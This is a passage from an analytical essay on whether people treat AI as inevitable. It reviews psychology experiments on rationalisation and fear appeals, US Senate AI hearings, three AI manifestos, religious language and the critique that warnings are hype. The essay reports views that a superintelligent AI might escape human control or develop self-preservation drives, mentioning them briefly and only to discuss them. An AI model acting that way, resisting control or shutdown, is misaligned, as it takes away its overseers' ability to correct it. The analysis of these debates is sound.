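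A possible objection is that a law may simply sound better if it is certain to pass. To address this, Laurin and colleagues gave 258 Americans an article about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most versions said that the government planned to ban it. Half of the participants read about the United States and half about India. People who read about a definite ban at home cared less about using their phones at the wheel than people who read about a definite ban in India. Those who read that the ban at home might still fail cared more. It made no measurable difference whether that ban had a quite small or a reasonable chance of failing.

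In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin explained that there is no point in fighting a restriction that can't be beaten: "I'm better off if I just give up." But if there is a chance of winning, wanting the forbidden thing more motivates people to fight.

If this carries over to AI, saying that AGI is certain may encourage people to accept it, while saying that it is very likely unless governments act may encourage them to resist it, even if the two probabilities are as close as 100% and 95%.

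But this doesn't fit easily with the tuition experiment, in which students grew more accepting as the stated chance of higher fees rose from 20% to 80%, although no students were told the change was certain. Perhaps people treat higher fees differently from a ban, because a ban takes away something they were free to do. The tuition experiment also had no group without a forecast, so we can't tell whether reading "80%" made students more or less accepting than they would otherwise have been. These experiments suggest that people sometimes come to terms with what they expect, but they don't show how certain it has to seem.

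Laurin and colleagues also point out that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, such as a law under which the state arranges all marriages. Human extinction must be at least as hard to rationalise, so their results are probably a better guide to how an office worker would react to a compulsory chatbot than to a risk of extinction. Her employer can also make the chatbot certain by announcing a start date, but nobody has the authority to do that for AGI.

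How the employer introduces the chatbot may matter too. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they noticed it but had little mental capacity to spare. The office worker may therefore accept a chatbot more easily if it arrives in a routine software update than if her employer tells her that she is no longer allowed to work without it.

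### After a change takes effect

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin reported field studies of three real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. People rationalised each change more once it had taken effect than when they were only expecting it. Laurin registered her plans for one of the studies in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a favourable result afterwards.

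In *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Laurin describes people as "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better". She couldn't randomly assign people to live under a ban, so something else that happened at the same time could have changed their minds. Such a coincidence is less likely in three separate cases.

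Two of Laurin's three cases were government restrictions, so they resemble AI regulation more than AI itself. A legislator who hesitates over a strict AI law because voters dislike it could expect their opposition to soften once the law is in force. By the same reasoning, one could also conclude that an AI company should release a product before the public has finished arguing about it.

The effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, and that attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. People also don't seem to be getting used to every part of AI. Opposition to local data centres grew during the first half of 2026, even though hundreds were already running. That would fit the speed-limit results if people think they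 can still block new centres.

### Faith in progress

The participants in these studies were adjusting to particular events. Some people have a more general faith that technology will make things better, which may be a response to feeling powerless. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four studies of this idea that Rutjens first published with Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt in 2010. The studies were based on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who lack control over their own lives look for reassurance that the world is under control. Religious people may find it in God. Rutjens proposed that others find it in the belief that progress will eventually allow humanity to get things under control.

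In one experiment, participants recalled a recent event they either could or couldn't control, then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion and rated its author. In another, 155 participants gave three reasons why the future is controllable or uncontrollable. Some then rated the progress essay's author, while others rated the writer of an equally critical essay about the Dutch railways. In the last experiment, 43 participants drew lines on a graph to show how much better or worse they expected technology and morality to become.

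| Measure | Participants led to feel a lack of control | Participants led to feel in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the author who called progress an illusion, 36 participants (1 to 9) | 4.42 | 5.63 |
| Same essay, in the larger experiment | 4.06 | 5.01 |
| Rating of the author who criticised the railways | 4.61 | 4.71 |
| Expected technological progress by 2100 (rise in the line, mm) | 17.8 | 14.1 |
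| Expected moral progress by 2100 (rise in the line, mm) | 6.8 | 1.1 |

The ratings for the railway essay suggest that a lack of control didn't just make people irritable with critics. Rutjens also compared 25 students on a flight with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress, but they weren't randomly assigned to the flight, so they may already have differed from the students on campus.

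If Rutjens is right, people who feel they have no say over AI might take comfort in believing it will turn out well. That would help explain the hopeful kind of technology worship but not the fearful kind, since Rutjens describes faith in progress as faith that people will gain control over the world.

However, the underlying theory did badly in a larger test. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) repeated an influential experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Threatening people's sense of control did not increase their belief in a controlling God. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Kay, who helped develop the theory, was on the team, so hostility to the theory is unlikely to explain the result.

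Faith in progress could still work differently from faith in God, and the passengers in Rutjens's study were no more religious than the students on campus. But his experiments relied on the same theory and had far fewer participants, so they are weak evidence that feeling powerless makes people believe in progress.

Marijn Meijers and Rutjens describe four experiments on the effects of belief in scientific progress in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). Students read one of two newspaper articles, according to the British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment* (2014). One praised medical advances and new technologies for fighting climate change. The other said that diseases such as cancer remained unsolved and that technology could help the environment only to a limited extent.

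Students who read the optimistic article expressed less environmentally friendly attitudes, for example about sorting waste, and chose to spend less on air filters for an imaginary factory. They were also less likely to choose organic products in a virtual food shop, though this difference was only marginally significant. One of the three products in each of the shop's six categories was organic, according to Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior*.

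Meijers and Rutjens think that the optimistic article made the world seem more orderly, and that people feel less need to act in an orderly world. Scientific American's *Trust in Science Reduces Concerns about Climate Change* gives a simpler explanation, that people who expect science to deal with the climate see little reason to take shorter showers. The students were spending imaginary money, however. And because one article affirmed progress and the other questioned it, there is some doubt about whether the first made its readers do less or the second made its readers do more.

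These results apply most directly to problems that AI is supposed to solve. Someone who expects AI to fix the climate, for example, might see less reason to save energy. When AI itself is the danger, the equivalent reassurance would be that engineers will find a way to control it. Someone who believed this might lose interest in rules on how fast companies can build AI, but the reason would be confidence that AI can be controlled rather than a belief that it is inevitable.

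### Worry and efficacy

A different explanation is needed for why people who expect AI to go badly do nothing. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening health messages lead some people to protect themselves and others to avoid thinking about the threat.

According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the warning. If it seems large, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she is able to take it. If she thinks both are true, she acts to reduce the danger. Otherwise she tries to reduce her fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

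Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ruth, both think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in their lifetimes, and both lose sleep over it. Their state legislature is considering a bill that would stop companies from releasing AI systems that fail a safety test. Ana has heard that the vote will be close, and that their representative is undecided and counts calls from voters. Ruth has heard that companies would release the same systems from another state. The sisters are equally worried, but the model predicts that Ana will call the representative and that Ruth will change the subject when Ana mentions the bill.

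Now suppose Ruth learns that the bill would apply to companies everywhere that sell to people in the state, but also hears that the representative has promised to vote against it. She now thinks the law would work, but she doesn't think she can help pass it, so the model still predicts that she will avoid the subject. If she then hears that the representative is wavering, she has a reason to call, even though her worry has stayed at 10% throughout.

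The model also predicts that if a documentary made both sisters more afraid before Ruth had heard any of this, Ana would do more and Ruth would try harder not to think about it. So a campaign that frightens people about AI while telling them that nobody can stop it might produce less action than a calmer one, because that belief would convince them that no available action would work.

The evidence for the model is mixed. In a 2015 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they included something people could do. But they found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Ruth might therefore do less than Ana without avoiding the subject, and might even do a little more than if nobody had frightened her.

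Most of this research is about health, where people can often protect themselves by acting alone. A smoker who quits benefits even if nobody else quits. Ana's call helps only if many other people call too, so she needs to believe in her group's influence as well as her own. But too much confidence in the group could make her less likely to call, because her call hardly matters if thousands of other people are sure to call.

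### Messages about AI

Researchers testing messages about AI have mostly varied the danger described. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

The paper suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate stories of extinction to their own lives. Another possible reason, based on Witte's model, is that few people know what they could do about extinction, whereas parents can keep a chatbot away from a child and workers can ask their union to negotiate over automation. Or perhaps respondents found extinction less believable than losing a job. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to keep the danger the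 same and change what people thought they could do about it.

Some also worry that talk of extinction makes people neglect the harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, the participants were from the United States and Britain. They read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

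Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more anyway. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so a new fear must replace an old one. Hoes carefully concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

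The experiments tested the effect of a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. A participant can also say she is very concerned about ten risks without choosing between them, but a ministry with one small team of AI specialists has to decide which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

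*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of existential risk creates hype, which draws investment into AI and attention away from its current harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. It also asks why more investment would have to distract anyone from current harms. But it grants that talk of existential risk could distract people to some extent if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down present harms.

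We can learn little about fatalism from Hoes and Gilardi's result, because people can read that AI may cause a catastrophe without reading that the catastrophe is unavoidable. Concern is also only half of what predicts action in Witte's model, so the participants may have finished the experiment more worried about extinction but no more willing to act.

Another kind of experiment has people choose between policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI and said which they preferred and how strongly they supported each. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design can show what sort of regulation people want, but not whether they would want less of it if they thought AI would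 develop the same way regardless.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments told some people that AI was inevitable and others that it was a matter of choice, and then measured what they wanted to do about it. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Participants would read one of three versions of a short article, all with the same description of AI's abilities and dangers. One version would say that AGI will arrive whatever governments do, another would say that it is very likely but governments could still prevent it, and the third would not mention the question. Half the readers of each version would also read that engineers can keep such systems under control, and the other half would read that they can't. This would separate the effect of believing that people can't steer AI development from the effect of believing that they can't control the resulting systems.

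Researchers would then need to check what participants took from the article. If participants conclude from "AGI is inevitable" that AI must already be very powerful, that belief, rather than a belief in inevitability, might explain any change in their behaviour. So researchers should ask them what they think AI can do, how worried they are, and whether they think a law would make any difference.

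Laurin and colleagues' theory predicts that people who read that AGI is certain will like the idea more than those who read nothing about its chances, and that people who read that governments could still prevent it will like it less. Witte's model predicts that readers who think nothing can be done will do less than other readers who are just as worried.

It would be better to measure whether participants write to a politician or give away some of their payment than to ask whether they support a slowdown. Majorities already tell pollsters that a slowdown would be a good thing, and saying so commits them to nothing. If 20% of one group and 25% of another would write, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 6,600 for all six, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 76 students in the speed-limit experiment, but fewer than Hoes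 and Gilardi recruited. Online participants might still react differently from legislators, who hear inevitability claims from people who want something from them.

Finally, the experiment should give participants more than one way to act. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI is coming may stop supporting a ban and start supporting safety tests or help for people who lose their jobs. Researchers who measured only support for a ban would mistake this change for fatalism.

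## How speeches, hearings and religious language present AI

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, where some speakers said that nobody could hold the technology back. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the hearings, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Unlike poll respondents, who have little to gain from their answers, many of these witnesses had a stake in what the senators decided.

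### Inevitability in the Senate

Leach found that senators took up three views of AI put forward by representatives of technology companies: that it will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building it. She calls the third view AI nationalism.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the most direct claim of inevitability. He told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send the software around the world at the press of a button. This is a good reason to think that nobody can recall existing software, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could slow the development of future systems, since the largest of them need huge numbers of the chips that Nvidia sells.

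Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was less direct. He told the first hearing that his company could give people and institutions time to come to grips with the technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and drop it on the world all at once. Leach criticizes him for leaving out the option of not building it, and treats the omission as an unspoken claim that the technology is inevitable. But he may only have been comparing ways to release a product.

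Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, used the idea that AI is unstoppable to set aside a proposed pause. In 2023, a letter signed by scientists and others had called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. At the second hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with no rules. Two of the three witnesses that day, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter.

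Leach concludes that a logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss any legislation that would slow AI or "meaningfully shape" it. Blumenthal's words support a narrower conclusion, that he thought a pause would not happen. He also complained that the gold rush had no rules and few "law enforcers", and legislators can supply both. He chaired hearings called "Principles for Regulation" and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence", which suggests he thought laws could shape AI to some extent.

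Leach's criticism is more persuasive if it is limited to the pause. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he still treated the failure of a pause as something to forecast. Unlike Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, who can only predict what Congress will do about AI, Blumenthal helps decide it. When a senator with that much influence over a proposal says it won't happen, he makes it less likely.

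Russell's example shows that someone can see enormous pressure to build AI without thinking that people must give in to it. He told the same hearing that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the American stock market. He called this sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Yet he had asked laboratories to stop for six months, so he presumably thought they could do so.

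Leach also accuses the industry of contradicting itself, because its representatives said both that AI was inevitable and that strict rules would hold it back. The two claims can both be true if AI will inevitably advance somewhere in the world, but not necessarily in the United States. Dally spoke of preserving the American lead, which the country could lose while the technology advanced elsewhere. This is a coherent argument against regulation at home, but it depends on what other countries would do if the United States slowed down, and none of the passages Leach quotes gives evidence about that.

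### Whether the witnesses persuaded the senators

Leach used thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads a body of text, marks passages and groups them into themes. This works well for finding out which ideas came up, who expressed them and how the wording changed as others repeated them. For example, Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

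It is hard to tell from transcripts who influenced whom. Leach says Senator Cory Booker invoked the same metaphor as Dally when Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker said this at the first hearing and Dally spoke at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. He may have picked it up from a lobbyist, a newspaper or ordinary English. Live Science readers used the same image in comments on whether to stop AI.

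Leach gives examples of each view rather than counts, so we can't tell how many senators thought AI inevitable or how often anyone disagreed. She also set out to find how powerful groups shape what others see as their own interests. A researcher with that aim will probably notice agreement between senators and executives more readily than disagreement.

Her description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry is also open to question. Of the 21 people on her list, she classes eight simply as industry and gives another five some present or past tie to it, including Bengio, who wanted a pause, and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. The industry's share of the witnesses is 62% if those five are counted as its representatives and 38% if they are not.

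Leach supports her view that such language matters with Winner's account of a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Winner thought that many people dismissed the machine's opponents as enemies of progress and so never properly considered their complaint. If he was right, people's assumptions about technology affected whose losses they took seriously.

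A researcher could test whether the witnesses changed senators' minds about AI by comparing what those senators said before and after the testimony, and doing the same for senators who hadn't heard it. Interviews with the senators' staff would also help. Without such evidence, it is just as possible that senators and executives were both repeating views that were common in 2023.

### Three manifestos

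Scholars also accuse people other than executives of determinism. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined one text from each of three groups that disagree about AI. They chose the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to represent people who warn of existential risk; the investor Marc Andreessen to represent accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent critics who focus on AI's present harms.

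They asked four questions of each text:

1. What will the society of the future look like, and is AI a threat to it, a solution to its problems or a source of progress?
2. Which social groups win and lose, and which values matter most?
3. Does AI continue the history of technical progress or break with it?
4. Is AI's development inevitable, or can people shape it?

| Text | What will happen if nobody intervenes | Policy it favours |
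| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone | An international halt or strict controls, with a global "off switch" |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Markets and technology produce ever more abundance | As little regulation as possible |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI entrenches existing inequality | Research led by the communities it affects, and a right to refuse to build harmful systems |

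Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people take the action its author prefers. But an engineer who warns that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it doesn't believe the collapse is inevitable, and none of the three texts clearly presents AI as inevitable either. MIRI thinks that a superintelligent system would escape control but that governments could still prevent anyone from building it. DAIR insists that people can refuse to build harmful technology. Even Andreessen, who sounds the most certain about progress, treats regulators as a danger to it, which suggests he thinks they could slow it down.

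Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger objection when they say that each text presents one response as the only way out. A reader might accept MIRI's description of the danger but think that a worldwide halt is politically impossible. She would then be frightened and see nothing she could do, and Witte's model predicts that people in that position avoid the subject. So a text can discourage people from acting even though its author believes that they can act.

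These three manifestos are probably more categorical than the average member of each group, because one text can't represent a whole movement and people write manifestos to rally supporters. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that some critics of present harms think those harms are too deeply embedded for any reform to work. That view would be real fatalism, but they cite other scholars' books as evidence of it, and DAIR's text calls for action.

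Governments also describe AI as inevitable. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach found in 2022 that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all did so, then called for national leadership and new policies. In these documents, inevitability is a reason to act. The officials who wrote them apparently believed they could influence who would lead in AI and who would benefit, even if they couldn't influence whether it came. Researchers in the UCL survey who thought AGI inevitable but wanted it sooner may have reasoned similarly.

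Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in laws, but this part of their argument is weak. They say, for example, that the European Union's AI Act is subtly deterministic because it sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance. The Act may well be too rigid, as they argue, but legislators who decide in advance which uses to restrict are trying to steer AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they cannot explain how ideas like MIRI's or Andreessen's would reach policymakers.

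### Thirty years of newspaper fears

The fear of losing control of AI was growing in the press long before ChatGPT. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined New York Times coverage from January 1986 to mid-2016. Paid online workers marked the hopes and concerns in some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, taken from more than three million articles. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

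However, this trend is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. Three workers read each paragraph, and Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of them saw it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. With so few mentions, a handful of mistakes in the early years could considerably change the size of the increase.

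Fast and Horvitz then trained a program to recognise the same fear in posts on Reddit, a large discussion website, and found a similar trend there between 2010 and 2015. This makes it less likely that the rise was specific to one newspaper.

Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Journalists also did not always describe AI as an advancing force. Complaints that it was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when the industry was failing to deliver what it had promised.

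A news article can express fear of losing control of AI while also suggesting that people can steer it. In 2009, the New York Times reported that a group of computer scientists, alarmed by advances in AI, was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The workers who labelled articles for Fast and Horvitz's study would have marked the fear in such a paragraph, but they had no category for the idea that researchers might hold back. The study therefore shows how often the newspaper mentioned the fear, but not how often it presented AI as unstoppable.

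### People who worship AI, and people who ask it for advice

A few people worship AI, or say that they will. Anthony Levandowski founded his church, Way of the Future, in 2015, and two years later told *Wired* that engineers were going to create what "will effectively be a god". He meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes, and asked what else anyone would call it. According to Epstein, he closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting the church and said that a "couple thousand people" were joining him, which is very few for a religion even if the figure is right.

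Epstein considers a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk more influential than the church. Someone using the name Roko posted it on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. It imagines that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, eventually banned discussion of the idea and said it had caused some readers psychological damage. Epstein compares the idea to hell, but he gives no figure for how many readers believed it, and some may have found it disturbing without believing it.

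Some chatbot users believe the programs have supernatural powers, such as fortune telling. Journalists have described individual cases, but nobody seems to have counted these users. Pollsters have instead asked the milder question of whether people would take religious advice from AI. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians in the United States said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth. It also reports that 30% of all American adults, and 44% of millennials, thought AI's spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's.

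Despite these figures, Barna also found that asking about faith ranked near the bottom of practising Christians' actual uses of AI. In an Ipsos poll for the broadcaster NPR, published in September 2026, 11% of AI users had ever sought spiritual guidance from it and 6% were doing so at the time. In Barna's survey, 83% of practising Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, which suggests that they did not regard it as a god.

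Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73% of Americans in a Pew survey thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Pew asked the general public what role AI should have, while Barna asked practising Christians what they would trust, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

People who ask a chatbot to explain a psalm are treating it as a knowledgeable adviser, like a librarian. If they defer to it too readily, they are doing what Postman complained about, which is handing authority to machines. We can't infer from this whether they think AI is unstoppable.

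### Religious language

Religious language about AI is easier to find than evidence of religious belief. Leach quotes a former Google executive's claim that the company is "creating God", and Elon Musk warned in 2014 that developers of AI risked "summoning a demon". Nobody seems to have measured how often developers talk like this. Epstein and other writers collect the most striking examples, which illustrate the habit but are poor evidence of how common it is.

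Critics use the same vocabulary, perhaps more often. They write about prophets, machine gods and salvation, usually to suggest that the people they criticise have abandoned reason. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI with Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world. Thelot argues that both begin with a flawed world and a prophecy, followed by a time of suffering, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and finally a paradise. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who work out how to make a superintelligence share human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for making policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

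The conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. In Thelot's own example of a secular story with this pattern, scientists find a way to divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and a resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't make the astronomers who look for them wrong. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. That is a good reason to distrust another date calculated from scripture, but a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast based on what AI systems have done in tests. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction either, because nobody would be alive to record it.

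People can also use religious language to insist that humans are in charge of technology. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, is about AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In the passages quoted in Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*, he says that technology is not "inherently evil" or hostile to humanity, but that it is not neutral either, because it reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it.

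Leo's view is close to that of people who think society shapes technology. He names the people who steer it, as Melman did when he wrote that men could be captives only of other men. In the encyclical, as quoted by LaPresse (2026), he describes humanity as facing "a decisive choice", a phrase that someone who believed in inevitability would not use.

Leo also criticises passivity. Opus Dei's *“Magnifica Humanitas,” Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical* (2026) carries a passage in which he says that, while some people compete over the future of technology, most are "watching and waiting" and merely hoping for the best. He gives no survey evidence there, but his claim fits the British survey in which most people felt unable to influence AI.

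Pope Leo XIV disagrees with the hopeful kind of technology worship most strongly about human weakness. Levandowski looks forward to a being that knows everything and might guide us. Leo asks people to accept human limitations as "a natural and positive reality", in a passage that Rahan Parish's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reproduces. Someone who agrees with Leo could still expect AI to surpass people at most tasks, but would see no reason to revere it for that.

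### Whether warnings are hype

Some critics think warnings about superintelligence are a profitable kind of technology worship. O'Sullivan's Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the people who warn most loudly are the ones building the systems. If a company says its product might one day end the world, investors may conclude that the product is extraordinarily powerful and worry less about the company's lack of steady profit. The warning also makes the company's leaders look like reluctant guardians of humanity whom governments should consult. O'Sullivan uses the phrase "the manufacture of inevitability" for the way constant repetition makes speculation seem like destiny.

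Campolo and Crawford make a related criticism, which they call enchanted determinism, but they worried about companies avoiding blame for the systems they already sell. O'Sullivan worries more that people will stop asking whether anyone should build AGI at all, and will leave the decision to a few technologists.

O'Sullivan supports his case with the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them and Altman. Altman soon returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan takes this to show that talk of saving humanity is dropped when it conflicts with money. The episode is decent evidence about who had power over OpenAI, but not about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. If it would be, a company that puts money first is a reason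 for more concern.

O'Sullivan also claims that warnings distract people from present harms, such as those to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that warnings don't make readers worry less about present harms, though the warnings may still distract governments. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. That is a fair criticism of earlier forecasts, but the predicted date moved 13 years closer between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

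The claim that warnings help companies avoid regulation is harder to support. O'Sullivan says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on the largest and most capable models, which he takes as a sign that governments care too much about speculative dangers. But those models belong to the companies that supposedly benefit from the warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement about the risk of extinction, also asked for more regulation of AI companies. It helped to draft a California bill that would have made safety tests compulsory and companies legally liable, though the governor rejected it.

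One possible answer is that big companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But Altman told the senators that new laws shouldn't stop innovation by smaller companies or open-source projects, which is the opposite of what that strategy would need, though he may not have meant it.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agrees that the warnings are hype but fears they will lead to too much regulation. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls them the latest in a series of panics, after those about famine, overpopulation and the end of oil. He thinks companies and commentators use frightening stories to get attention, and that laws based on such fears would stifle economies. Lewis and O'Sullivan expect the warnings to have nearly opposite effects on policy, but neither offers much evidence of what the warnings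 have caused.

Lewis makes an exception to his list of false alarms for nuclear war, which he accepts once threatened human existence. He says countries have reduced the danger by dismantling weapons. In that case, people believed a warning about a technology and acted on it. His other examples show that many warnings are wrong, but he needs a further argument to show that the warning about AI is wrong too.

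Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers linked the danger to machines becoming conscious or gaining some other mental state. Few discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. This omission is serious because an account of an AI takeover that doesn't mention who built the system and who supplies its electricity also leaves out most of the people who could prevent it.

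Bareis and colleagues reviewed only papers listed in two academic databases because they hoped to examine the work that had faced the most scrutiny. But they also observe that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate, so they may have missed some of the better arguments along with many worse ones. The worry about control doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Field, for example, asked survey respondents whether advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, and someone can expect that without thinking the AI would feel anything.

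Defenders of the warnings can reply that people who issue warnings usually believe it is still possible to act. Bengio and Russell, for example, would have had little reason to sign the letter otherwise. MIRI predicts extinction, but it also describes a narrow period in which governments could prevent it. Calling such people believers in inevitability confuses their belief that AI is dangerous with a belief that nobody can choose to stop it.

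This reply doesn't cover every warning. A hurricane forecaster wants people to board up their windows but doesn't think anyone can stop the storm. Similarly, an executive can warn workers to prepare for AGI while treating its arrival as settled. So it matters what the speaker asks people to do. A speaker who asks them to stop or delay the technology must think they can steer it. O'Sullivan's suspicion is more reasonable when the speaker only asks them to adapt, or to trust his company to build it carefully.

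The other reply is that a claim can be both useful to a company and true. A firm that sells smoke alarms benefits when people are afraid of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The firm's interest is a reason to check its statistics and to see whether people who don't sell alarms agree. Many people who warn about AI don't run AI companies, and some of them ask for things that would cost the companies money. O'Sullivan would answer that their views aren't independent, because wealthy donors who already worry about superintelligence have paid for much of the research on it. This funding could explain why so many people study the question, but someone still has to examine their arguments to find out whether they are right.

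Some executives warn that AGI could be catastrophic while racing to build it. O'Sullivan infers that their warnings are politics disguised as prediction. But an executive might sincerely fear AGI and also accept the common argument that he should build it first because a rival will build it anyway. He needs to believe AGI is inevitable to reconcile his work with his fear. That belief also serves his interests, because without it the obvious response to his warning would be to ask him to stop.

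## Whether AI development can be stopped or steered

An executive who says that a rival will build AGI anyway has an interest in believing it, but he may still be right. His argument needs three premises:

1. Advanced AI is feasible.
2. Someone will always have a strong reason to build it.
3. No coalition can restrain everyone who has such a reason.

If all three are true, somebody will eventually build advanced AI, whatever the rest of the world decides. It doesn't follow that nobody can influence when it is built, who builds it or what safeguards it has, though people who accept the conclusion often talk as if it did.

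### Testing the premises

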